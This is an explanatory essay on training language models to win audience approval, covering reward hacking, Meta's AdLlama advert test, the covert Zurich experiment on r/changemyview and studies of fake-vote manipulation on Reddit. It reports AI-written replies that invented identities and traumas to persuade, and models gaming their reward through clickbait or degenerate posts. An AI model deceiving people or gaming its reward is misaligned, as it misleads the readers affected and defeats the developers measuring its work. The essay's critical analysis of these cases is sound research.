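Training won over the simulated readers every time, but unsupported numbers became more common in only three of the eight cases, all involving Qwen. For Llama, they always became less common. Before training, Qwen's rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, while Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. The simulated audiences had no influence on the untrained models, so changes of a point or two could be chance. Qwen's rise to 4.79% is probably real, but it does not show that training for likes generally makes models invent figures.

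The results for the other tasks were more consistent. Misleading claims in sales pitches and populist language in campaign statements rose in all eight cases, though often by small amounts.

The simulated readers saw only the posts and not the article, so they could not check a death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could use outside knowledge and penalise inventions. They tested their results on people only for the sales task, using Llama. Participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is encouraging for the use of simulated audiences in place of shoppers. But no person judged the social media posts, so the 7.5 points reflect only GPT-4o-mini's simulated preferences.

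### Reinforcement learning and Meta's adverts

The best field evidence comes from advertising. Facebook has long let advertisers submit several versions of an advert's text while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Differences in clicks between the versions are then mostly due to the text, so they show its effect much more clearly than Reddit votes do.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used these records to train a model called AdLlama. They collected about 7 million pairs of human-written texts that had each been seen at least 2,000 times, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner of each pair. They then trained a reward model with the same loss that Kumar and colleagues used for Reddit replies. On new pairs, it picked the winner about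 57% of the time. A model they trained to predict click-through rates directly was worse at telling similar texts apart.

Next they trained the writer, a version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters. For an original advert x and a generated text y, training aimed to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, π is the writer being trained, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer has drifted from π_ref. It is the average, over the texts the writer produces, of the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each text is under π as under π_ref. A text that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 to this average, which is multiplied by the weight β. The last term subtracts α for each token, because the writer otherwise tended to produce text that was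 too long.

The weight β controls how strongly the reward model shapes the writing. In theory, the ideal writer under this objective produces each text with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp[(r(x, y) − α × length(y)) ÷ β]

If the original model was equally likely to write two texts of equal length, and one earns a reward one point higher, then at a β of 1 the writer is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the text with the higher reward. At a β of 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the writer produces almost nothing except the texts the reward model rates highest, including any it overrates. Real training only approximates these ratios.

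Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an imitation model trained on curated rewrites of adverts. AdLlama was the imitation model after further training with reinforcement learning. Both models suggested new versions of text the advertiser had written, and the advertiser could use, edit or ignore them.

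Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, or about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be tiny. Without adjusting for differences between advertisers, the gap in total clicks per view was larger, 3.44% against 3.04%.

Some of the gain may come from having more versions of each advert to choose from. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, and Meta's system tends to show the ones that perform best, which amounts to best-of-n selection based on real readers' responses. The test cannot separate this effect from the quality of the writing.

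This was a legitimate use, since readers saw adverts on a platform that sells them and advertisers approved the text before it ran. The test measured clicks rather than votes, and a click shows curiosity more than approval. Advertisers also pay for their views, whereas a Reddit post gets its readers through its ranking. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees. Still, unlike the other experiments here, the study tested generated text on real readers in their ordinary use of a platform.

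### Why a weak predictor can pay

The 57% accuracy understates how well the reward model tracked what readers wanted to click, because chance affects which text in a pair gets more clicks. A text with a true click-through rate of 3%, shown 2,000 times, gets 60 clicks on average, but chance could easily make that 45 or 75. A competing text with a true rate of 3.3%, shown as often, would get fewer clicks than the first about three times in ten. Even a perfect predictor of readers' tastes would therefore be right only about 70% of the time on such pairs. Many texts had more than 2,000 views, so the size of this effect varies.

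Suppose that click-through rates for different versions of one advert have a standard deviation of 20% of their average. By the best-of-n formula, using a 57% predictor to choose among ten versions would raise the expected rate by 0.34 × 20%, or about 7%. The 20% is an assumption, and Meta did not choose among ten drafts in this way, but a gain of the size it found is plausible even with such a weak model.

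A gain of 0.2 percentage points means two more clicks per thousand views, which an advertiser with one small campaign would never notice. Across a hundred million views, it means 200,000 more clicks. Similarly, someone who runs many accounts can collect the average gain in votes over thousands of posts.

For an individual Reddit post, the direct benefit would be small. Under the site's old ranking formula, a 6.7% higher score moved a post up as much as submitting it about 21 minutes later. But early gains can grow through the feedback between rank and comments that Chan and colleagues found on r/popular. No study has shown how large the total effect would be for text optimized against a community preference model.

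### Over-optimisation

A predictor's rating reflects both what readers like and the predictor's errors, and a writer trained to raise the rating will exploit both. At first, most of the improvement is real. As training continues, the writer produces text unlike anything in the predictor's training data, where the predictor's errors are larger. Eventually readers' interest falls even as the ratings keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by training models against a learned reward model and scoring the results with a separate "gold" model that stood in for the true goal. With enough training, the gold model's scores fell.

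This happened at Meta too. Jiang and colleagues found that training could reliably increase the reward, but after a certain number of steps the adverts became irrelevant or repetitive. They chose which saved version of the writing model to use by checking the versions against a second reward model trained on different data and asking people to compare a small number of texts. The 6.7% gain therefore came from a model whose training the team had deliberately limited. Penalising drift also helps, but other researchers have described settings where it does not prevent severe over-optimisation.

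A predictor that relies on comment length is easy to exploit. In Dong and colleagues' study, the most accurate predictor picked the more-liked of two random comments 88% of the time. When the two comments were similar in length and the predictor was given only the comments, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A writer trained against that predictor might learn little more than how long a comment should be.

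Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, ran into a whole series of such problems. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles for Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They scored past posts by counting nine points for a repost, four for a reply and one for a like, then subtracted the average for the same user's recent posts so that famous users would not dominate. The reward for a new post was high if it closely resembled a successful old one:

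reward = the highest value, over all past posts, of (similarity to that post × that post's success)

For the first 80 steps of training, the model wrote varied posts. After about 100 steps, all eight posts in every batch were identical, containing only the article's title and a link. This format avoided the penalties that Krishnan and Evans had set for bad writing. Training also compared each post with the average of its batch, so when all eight were identical, none scored above or below the average and training did not push the model to change. When the researchers penalised identical posts, the model began repeating phrases within a single post. When they added more penalties, it began copying its own instructions, which was safer than writing anything original.

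Krishnan and Evans fixed these problems by reducing the penalties and adding a short phase of harder training tasks. One of their examples of success is a post about DoorDash, an American delivery company, buying its British rival Deliveroo for $3.9 billion. The final version reverses the deal, saying that Deliveroo made an offer for DoorDash, and adds, "That's like buying 3.9 billion cookies!" The original model had made the same mistake. The reward did not depend on whether a post was true, so it did not favor correcting the mistake. Krishnan and Evans did not publish any of the posts on Bluesky. They tested the model on six prompts and call its improvements qualitative observations, so their study is more useful as a record of what goes wrong than as evidence of success.

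Corbitt (2025), who trains models commercially, describes the same pattern. In his talk *How to Train Your Agent*, he said that a model trained for long enough will almost always find a way to exploit the measure it is trained on. According to Web Directions' *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, one model learned to write a clickbait title for every story on Hacker News, a site where programmers vote on links. A title that works for one story would soon stop working if every story had it.

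Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, studied what happens when many writers optimize for the same ranking. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the documents in place of a community of voters, using 20 queries in each of six areas, including retail, news and debate. After each round, a simple statistical model identified which five of 25 measurable features, such as length, readability and number of citations, best distinguished the top 10% of documents. Another language model then rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to match the top ones on those five features, with instructions not to change the facts. The researchers repeated this for 20 rounds, while a third language model judged the documents' quality.

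At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better than the others. By the end, the correlation between resemblance and quality had fallen in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. In the web category, it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. To check whether rewriting alone caused the drop, the researchers also ran the process with randomly chosen features in three of the areas. The correlation barely changed in retail and debate, and in news it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 when documents were rewritten to fit the real ranking.

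Document quality changed little in several areas and improved in retail, but a feature that once helped to identify good documents became less informative as more writers adopted it. For example, if careful writers tend to use headings, headings are a sign of care only until everyone adds them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the correlations were weak from the start and the study may have missed features that mattered beyond the 25 it included.

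Gao and colleagues kept the ranker fixed for all 20 rounds, but a real community can tire of a format, mock it or ban it. A reward model trained on last year's votes would still rate that format highly. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated adverts back into training so the writer can keep up with trends. Someone posting to a community could do the same with the votes on each post.

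## The covert test on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested two methods, fine-tuning on past winners and best-of-n selection, on Reddit users who did not know about the test. Their accounts posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster can award it a "delta", after the symbol ∆ for change.

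Some of the replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, so the experiment tested on live users whether a model that has learned what a community rewards will earn more rewards there. The fine-tuned model earned about half as many deltas as the general-purpose models did. The researchers never published a full paper, and their results come from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary they circulated anonymously.

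### From a new post to a reply

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, first judged whether someone could answer each new post using only knowledge from before 2024. The researchers skipped posts that failed this test, because their models had little information about later events. They randomly assigned the rest to three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar in each.

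In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, another language model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told this profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to write the replies. The community-aligned condition used only GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment began.

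In every condition, the models wrote 16 drafts, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning draft for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it at least ten minutes later.

A knockout among 16 drafts needs only 15 comparisons, but it often eliminates the best draft. If the judge picks the better of two drafts with probability p, the best draft wins all four rounds with probability p⁴. A judge that is right 65% of the time, about as often as Kumar and colleagues' reward model on Reddit replies, would pick the best draft 18% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The researchers did not report their judge's accuracy. They also did not describe training it on the subreddit's votes or deltas, so it was probably not a community preference model.

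### The results

| Condition | Writer | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular members | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | mix of three models | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99 | 98 |
| Generic | mix of three models | 16.8% | 12–23% | 99 | 96 |
| Community-aligned | fine-tuned GPT-4o | 9.0% | 5–14% | 89 | 75 |
| Human baseline | subreddit members | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

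The human baseline is the share of people's direct replies that led to a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath them. Regular members had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts were regular members who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

All three conditions did far better than the average human reply. Personalisation made little or no difference. Its advantage over the generic condition was 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +10 if the three groups were about the same size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a far larger study, found that personalisation moved opinions by only an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and that no method of personalising added more than one point.

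The gap between the generic and community-aligned conditions is more interesting, but it rests on small numbers. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared from the subreddit, which left 478, or about 159 per condition. The published intervals fit groups of roughly that size, so deletions probably affected all three conditions about equally. With groups that size, the rates correspond to about 29 deltas for the personalised condition, 27 for the generic one and 14 for the community-aligned one.

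On those figures, the fine-tuned model was 7.8 points behind the generic condition, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 15 points (p ≈ 0.04). With two more deltas for the fine-tuned model, the gap would not have been statistically significant. The fine-tuned model probably did worse, but "half as well" is a rough estimate. The result is stronger evidence that learning from a community's past rewards gave the model no advantage.

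### Why learning from past winners may not have helped

The community-aligned condition differed from the other two in both its training and its choice of models. The generic condition drew on three models, so its drafts probably varied more, which helps best-of-n selection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* provides some support for this. When researchers used a reward model to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, open models became 2.32 points more persuasive, but commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggested that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for selection to help. To isolate the effect of training, the Zurich team would have had to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, with the same judge and the same number of drafts.

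The training data may also have been a poor guide. Deltas, like upvotes, depend partly on circumstances, in this case the poster's openness and the competing replies, so some features of winning comments had nothing to do with why they won. A model trained on these comments also learns to write like the subreddit's members, whose replies earn a delta 2.7% of the time. If general-purpose models already write replies that suit the subreddit better than most members' do, learning to imitate members could make the models worse.

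Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, fine-tuning on successful conversations made models only 0.26 points more persuasive, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). But in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 recruited Americans received texts on ten divisive issues, and texts from a model with 8 billion parameters changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more after it was fine-tuned on a collection of persuasive arguments.

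That study started from a much weaker model. The team first trained it on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade, then used this partly trained version as the baseline. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies here and raises doubts about how well the test measured persuasion. Together, the three experiments suggest that imitating successful examples can improve a weak model but adds little to a strong one.

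The subreddit matters too, because members of r/changemyview reward orderly, reasoned argument, which general-purpose models produce without special training. In VASTU, GPT-4o often rejected the short jokes and inside references that other subreddits upvoted. Fine-tuning on a community's past winners might help far more in a gaming forum than it did here.

### A delta is not an upvote

A delta records one person's decision, not a community's votes. *Change My View?* (2026), which tests how well language models can forecast deltas, calls the award idiosyncratic and says it almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. It also notes that the subreddit's members choose to be there for good-faith debate. A reply can persuade the poster without attracting many upvotes, and people may upvote a witty reply that persuaded no one.

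Upvotes matter more for ranking, but the researchers reported them only as a total. They wrote in their summary that the accounts had gained more than 10,000 comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which depends on votes. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report, gives a later figure of more than 20,000 upvotes.

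The two figures may both be right. The first covers 1,061 posts and the second a later total of 1,783 comments, which works out to about 9 and 11 per comment. Karma also reflects downvotes, unlike a count of upvotes. These averages don't show whether the replies did well, because the researchers published no comparable figure for human comments, and a few very popular replies could account for much of the total. The researchers also didn't break the votes down by condition, so readers can't tell whether the community-aligned replies, which earned fewer deltas, earned more upvotes.

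### Reconciling the totals

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is a success rate of 7.7%, about half the 14.6% average of the three conditions in the summary.

Part of the difference comes from timing, because the experiment was still running when the researchers wrote the summary. But timing can't explain all 722 extra comments. The accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, so 722 comments would have taken at least seven weeks, and the summary already covered the period up to March.

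Shadow bans probably explain some of the rest. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Other users can't see what a shadow-banned account posts, so its comments could not earn deltas. If the total of 1,783 comments includes those hidden ones, 7.7% understates how often visible comments earned deltas.

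The 14.6% is probably too high, because it leaves out more than half of the posts. Posters have less chance to read the replies and award a delta if they delete the post or moderators remove it. The summary's rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts that remained, which leaves 67 for the other 1,305 comments, or about 5%.

The accounts' success rate on posts whose authors could read the replies was therefore probably between 8% and 15%, or about three to five times the human baseline. The researchers did not say whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline. If they did not, the lower end of that range is the fairer comparison.

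### Invented people

Many of the replies relied on false claims about who was writing. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. In 42.9%, the writer claimed a personal identity, such as being a survivor or belonging to a profession or ethnic group. In 64.7%, the writer appealed to personal experience as a source of authority, and in 74.8%, the writer cited outside sources such as laws or research.

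Earlier studies of the subreddit had found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and that those that did relied mostly on experience. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI replies with human replies in the same discussions, so differences in topic or labelling may explain some of the contrast. The released comments are also not labelled by condition or model, so outsiders cannot use them to recheck the delta rates or to find out whether the fine-tuned model invented identities more or less often than the others.

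The moderators found AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Their announcement to members, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), quoted a long first-person account of statutory rape that a model made up. A researcher had approved each of these comments before it was posted.

These inventions make the experiment a clear case of gaming rather than ordinary writing. The delta rates measure how persuasive the replies were with the help of lies, and honest AI replies might have done less well.

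### Objections, defence and aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and asked to inform the members. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. They asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers refused (*'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'*, 2025). The moderators also complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the members about the experiment themselves.

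The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and collected personal details from their posting histories. They also said the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its original plan to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the ethics committee again. They thought the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, with no unwitting participants.

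The researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said consent-based studies cannot show how people respond to covert manipulation by bad actors, because participants know that someone may be trying to persuade them. They also said that they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible in a subreddit that receives about 7,000.

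The defence about realism has some merit, because replaying old discussions cannot show how a live poster would react to a new reply. But it does not explain why the accounts had to claim traumas and professions, or why the researchers couldn't have approached Reddit or the moderators first. The number of comments also doesn't measure the harm to trust. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still believe they were talking to people, and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose if they didn't. Gilbert and two colleagues at the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, called the experiment unethical, without qualification, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments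 in the Public Interest*.

The university's position was inconsistent. Before the experiment, its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow all of it. In its reply to the moderators, the university said that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before future experiments.

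Two days after the moderators' announcement, Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, condemned the experiment as "deeply wrong", morally as well as legally, and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts involved. By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish, a decision the university said was their own. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the summary after public access to the original ended, but no one can properly check the findings without the full data.

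### Studies with recruited participants

The experiment's finding that AI replies persuade better than most people's has held up well in later studies of people who had agreed to take part in research. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose their own topics and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, an AI system was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

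The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. This fits the long, source-heavy replies on r/changemyview, although speed matters less in a written forum. It also suggests the accounts could have done well without inventing identities. However, the experiments tested conversations, and the Zurich accounts posted only about one comment per discussion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages.

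The results on covert persuasion are less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed the chatbot to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. At the end, some participants who had used an unmodified chatbot had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

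Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason is that basic income seldom came up in the covert group. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes would still have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

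Velez and colleagues' study counters part of the Zurich team's defence because it tested covert persuasion on people who had signed up to use an experimental chatbot, without intruding on an existing community. The study also helps explain the high delta rates. People who post on r/changemyview have already named a subject and asked for arguments against their view, so a covert account doesn't have to wait for an opening. In most subreddits nobody has asked to be persuaded, so the same replies would probably change far fewer minds, though they could still collect upvotes.

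## What a few added votes do to a ranking

Fitted content has to win its votes from real readers. The older method is to add votes directly. Those votes raise a post's position, which brings more readers, some of whom also vote.

A simple model shows how much this loop can add. Suppose that each extra vote leads, on average, to k further votes from real readers, and that each of those leads to k more. Then v added votes become

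total extra votes = v × (1 + k + k² + …) = v ÷ (1 − k)

Ten added votes become 20 if k is 0.5 and 50 if k is 0.8. If nobody follows, k is 0 and they stay at ten. On a real post, k must fall as the post ages and runs out of new readers, but the formula still shows why the same few votes can do almost nothing for one post and a lot for another.

### What a better position is worth

Hacker News is a good place to see the effect of position, because it shows every reader roughly the same list. In 2014 it let users vote stories up but not down, and ranked them by

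ranking value = (upvotes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

with penalties for some stories. For a half-hour-old story with three upvotes, a fourth raises this value by 38%, which is enough to offset about half an hour of age. For a story of the same age with 100 upvotes, one more offsets about 40 seconds.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded the site's rankings every ten minutes for about two weeks. He compared stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Their ranking values were nearly the same, so their starting positions depended mostly on which other stories were in the ranking at that moment. Stories that started on the first page of 30 stories finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those on the third.

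An added vote helps a story mostly by improving its odds of starting on the first page. It doesn't multiply the story's final score by seven. Only about 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 stories submitted during those two weeks reached the main ranking.

Reposts on Reddit also show how much a post's success depends on circumstances. Stoddard cites a 2013 study by Gilbert, who found that users had submitted more than half of Reddit's popular images at least once before without getting a response. In r/videos, Stoddard looked at videos with more than a million YouTube views that eventually reached the top tenth of the subreddit's posts. Only 59% did so on their first submission.

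### The effect of seeing a score

Added votes can also influence readers without changing a comment's position. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on an unnamed news site that they said worked much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The site ordered comments by recency, so an added vote could only change the score that readers saw next to a comment.

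The next person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. For example, if 10 in 100 readers would have upvoted a comment without the added vote, about 13 would upvote it with the vote. Comments with an added upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score, according to MIT News.

Downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other readers to upvote the comment, and over time the two reactions cancelled out.

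In a 2013 blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explained that the team had to assign votes at random because good comments collect high scores anyway, so a high score followed by more upvotes doesn't prove influence. The added votes drew more people into voting, but the team found little evidence that they drew in a different kind of voter, such as people who upvote everything. Some readers seem to have changed their opinion of the comment. In a survey of Reddit users by Priestley and Mesoudi, though, respondents said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

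The herding also varied by topic. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, who worked on an earlier experiment on song downloads, asked whether the preference for positive votes was peculiar to this site. An experiment on one site can't answer that, and voting on Reddit turned out to be different.

### One vote on Reddit

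Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran the corresponding experiment on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a random delay of up to 60 minutes. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on a fast-rising post. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

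| Added vote | Average final score | Chance of reaching a score of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.02% | +24.6% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.15% | little change |
| Upvote on a comment | no significant change | little change |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% | −46.6% |

The effect was uneven. Half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, whether or not they had received an extra vote, so a typical post gained nothing. Most of the 11% average gain came from the minority of posts that became popular. An upvote made such posts slightly more common and their scores slightly higher.

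A downvote hurt comments more on Reddit than on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied, probably because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default. In a long discussion, one downvote may push a new comment out of view, where nobody can correct its score.

For posts, an upvote cast after an hour worked about as well as an immediate one, although Glenski and Weninger had expected immediate votes to matter most. The likely reason is that under Reddit's old "hot" rule, going from a score of 1 to 2 raised a post as much as being about 3.8 hours newer, whenever the vote came, and most posts still had a score near 1 after an hour. For comments, an upvote cast after an hour had no significant effect.

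The researchers are confident that posts gained mainly from better positions. That is plausible, but Reddit also showed readers the higher score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the influence that Muchnik and colleagues measured.

### Larger doses

Weninger has said that "three or four or five votes" are enough for a sizable impact, but the experiment he ran with Glenski added only one vote to each item. The evidence for adding several votes comes mostly from demonstrations without a control group.

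In the conference talk *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, Meer, Slaviero and Desai (2014) of the security firm Thinkst presented attacks they had carried out on polls, Twitter, news sites and Reddit. Radio Free Asia funded the research. On r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers, the researchers ran 50 fake accounts and easily got posts to the front page, as Vice reported. Moderators identified only 20 of the accounts. On r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million subscribers and far more activity, the researchers struggled to push posts up but could still push them down, in one case cutting a post's score from 70 to 30.

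If the team used about as many accounts on r/worldnews as on r/netsec, the fake accounts could have caused the whole 40-point drop themselves. There is no sign that real readers joined in, which means k in the model above was close to zero. The researchers advised downvoting a post before it has gathered support, because a post that drops out of sight stops receiving the upvotes that could rescue it. They did not tell Reddit's moderators about the test at the time, and apologised the following year.

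Two years later the journalists Jay McGregor and Phil Harper tried something similar for Forbes. They bought fake accounts for just under $200, posted an invented news story to r/UnitedKingdom and voted for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). It soon reached the subreddit's front page. They did the same with another invented story in r/Video, and the two posts took first and second place in their subreddits, according to TechSpot's *How Reddit can be gamed for a couple hundred bucks*.

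The posts reached the front pages of individual subreddits, though Harper described this as reaching the front page of Reddit. The test had only two posts and no untreated copies for comparison. It shows that a false story can reach the top of a national subreddit cheaply, but not how often the method works or how much of the final score came from real readers.

Experiments outside Reddit give mixed results on whether more early support attracts proportionally more later support. In field experiments announced by Stony Brook University and led by Arnout van de Rijt, people who received some early success went on to have more success than people who received none, but larger initial gifts did not lead to larger gains later. One part of that work added signatures to 200 online petitions and found no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues then repeated it with 400 closely matched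 petitions and a wider range of added signatures. Petitions given more signatures at the start attracted more real ones, though the effect was small. Upvotes may well respond more strongly, because upvoting takes only a click, while petition signers usually have to care about the cause.

### A simulated Reddit

Researchers outside Reddit can't run a large coordinated campaign on the site without harming its users, so Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) built a simulation for *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*. The simulated users post, comment and vote according to interests estimated from the histories of 2,500 highly active members of r/politics. A group of coordinated accounts then targets chosen content. The team ran the simulation under five of Reddit's sort orders, with a similar amount of coordinated activity each time, and compared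 how many views disinformation received with and without the coordinated accounts.

The "controversial" order, which favours posts with many upvotes and many downvotes, greatly increased views of disinformation over time. The "rising" order, which favours recent posts with many comments and upvotes, almost eliminated those views.

The first result makes sense, since a ranking that rewards disagreement can reward hostile votes as well as friendly ones. The second is harder to apply to other attacks because the team simulated brigading, in which members of one community descend on another, typically to vote its content down. A group that concentrated upvotes and comments on a new post might do much better, since "rising" favors posts with that kind of activity.

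Mehta and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their model is coarse. To keep it manageable, they sorted about 32,000 subreddits into 26 broad categories, using a classifier whose first choice was right about half the time. Every simulated user saw the same sort order, and nobody joined or left a subreddit. The simulation did not measure how any particular number of votes affects a real post, and it left out content written to please the audience.

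### Why small communities are easier to move

To reach the top of a subreddit, a post has to outscore other posts of about the same age. If the best of them has a score of 40, 50 fake accounts can put the post on top even if no real reader upvotes it. If the best has 4,000, the same accounts supply about 1% of the votes the post needs, and real readers have to supply the rest. The Thinkst researchers' experience on r/netsec and r/worldnews is consistent with this.

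The gap is even wider on site-wide feeds. In the audit of r/popular by Chan and colleagues, the median score was about 13,700, and posts typically received about 400 votes every ten minutes. Fifty fake votes would equal little more than a minute of normal voting at that rate. They would matter much earlier, when the post was still competing in its own subreddit for the chance to spread.

Glenski and Weninger's data seem to contradict this. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts, an added upvote had a significant effect in 22%, and the number of submissions a subreddit received explained only about 1% of the variation in significance. But the experiment was not well suited to this question, because even if all 93,019 posts had come from those 500 subreddits, each would have had about 62 posts per group on average, which is very few when a handful of posts collect most of the votes. Adding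 one vote is also a different test from adding 50, since one vote may have a similar effect on a new post anywhere, while a group of fake accounts can outvote everyone else only in a small community.

In small communities, regular members and moderators may recognise each other and notice strangers, but on r/netsec this was evidently not enough.

### Do the old numbers still apply?

The experiments on live votes date from 2016 or earlier, when a subreddit's front page looked the same to everyone and Reddit's formula was public. On a personalised feed, an added vote no longer moves a post by a known amount for every reader. The loop still exists in some form, as the audit of r/popular found for comments, but Chan and colleagues did not run their causal test on votes.

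Glenski and Weninger's experiment also gave the added votes favourable conditions. The researchers checked regularly that Reddit was still counting the votes, and attributed this partly to their program not targeting any subreddit, topic or author. Real manipulators do have a target, and platforms can discard votes that look coordinated, so a manipulator may gain less from each vote than the researchers did. The 11% and 25% figures are better read as evidence that small early differences can grow than as forecasts for a post submitted today.

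### Fake votes and fitted content together

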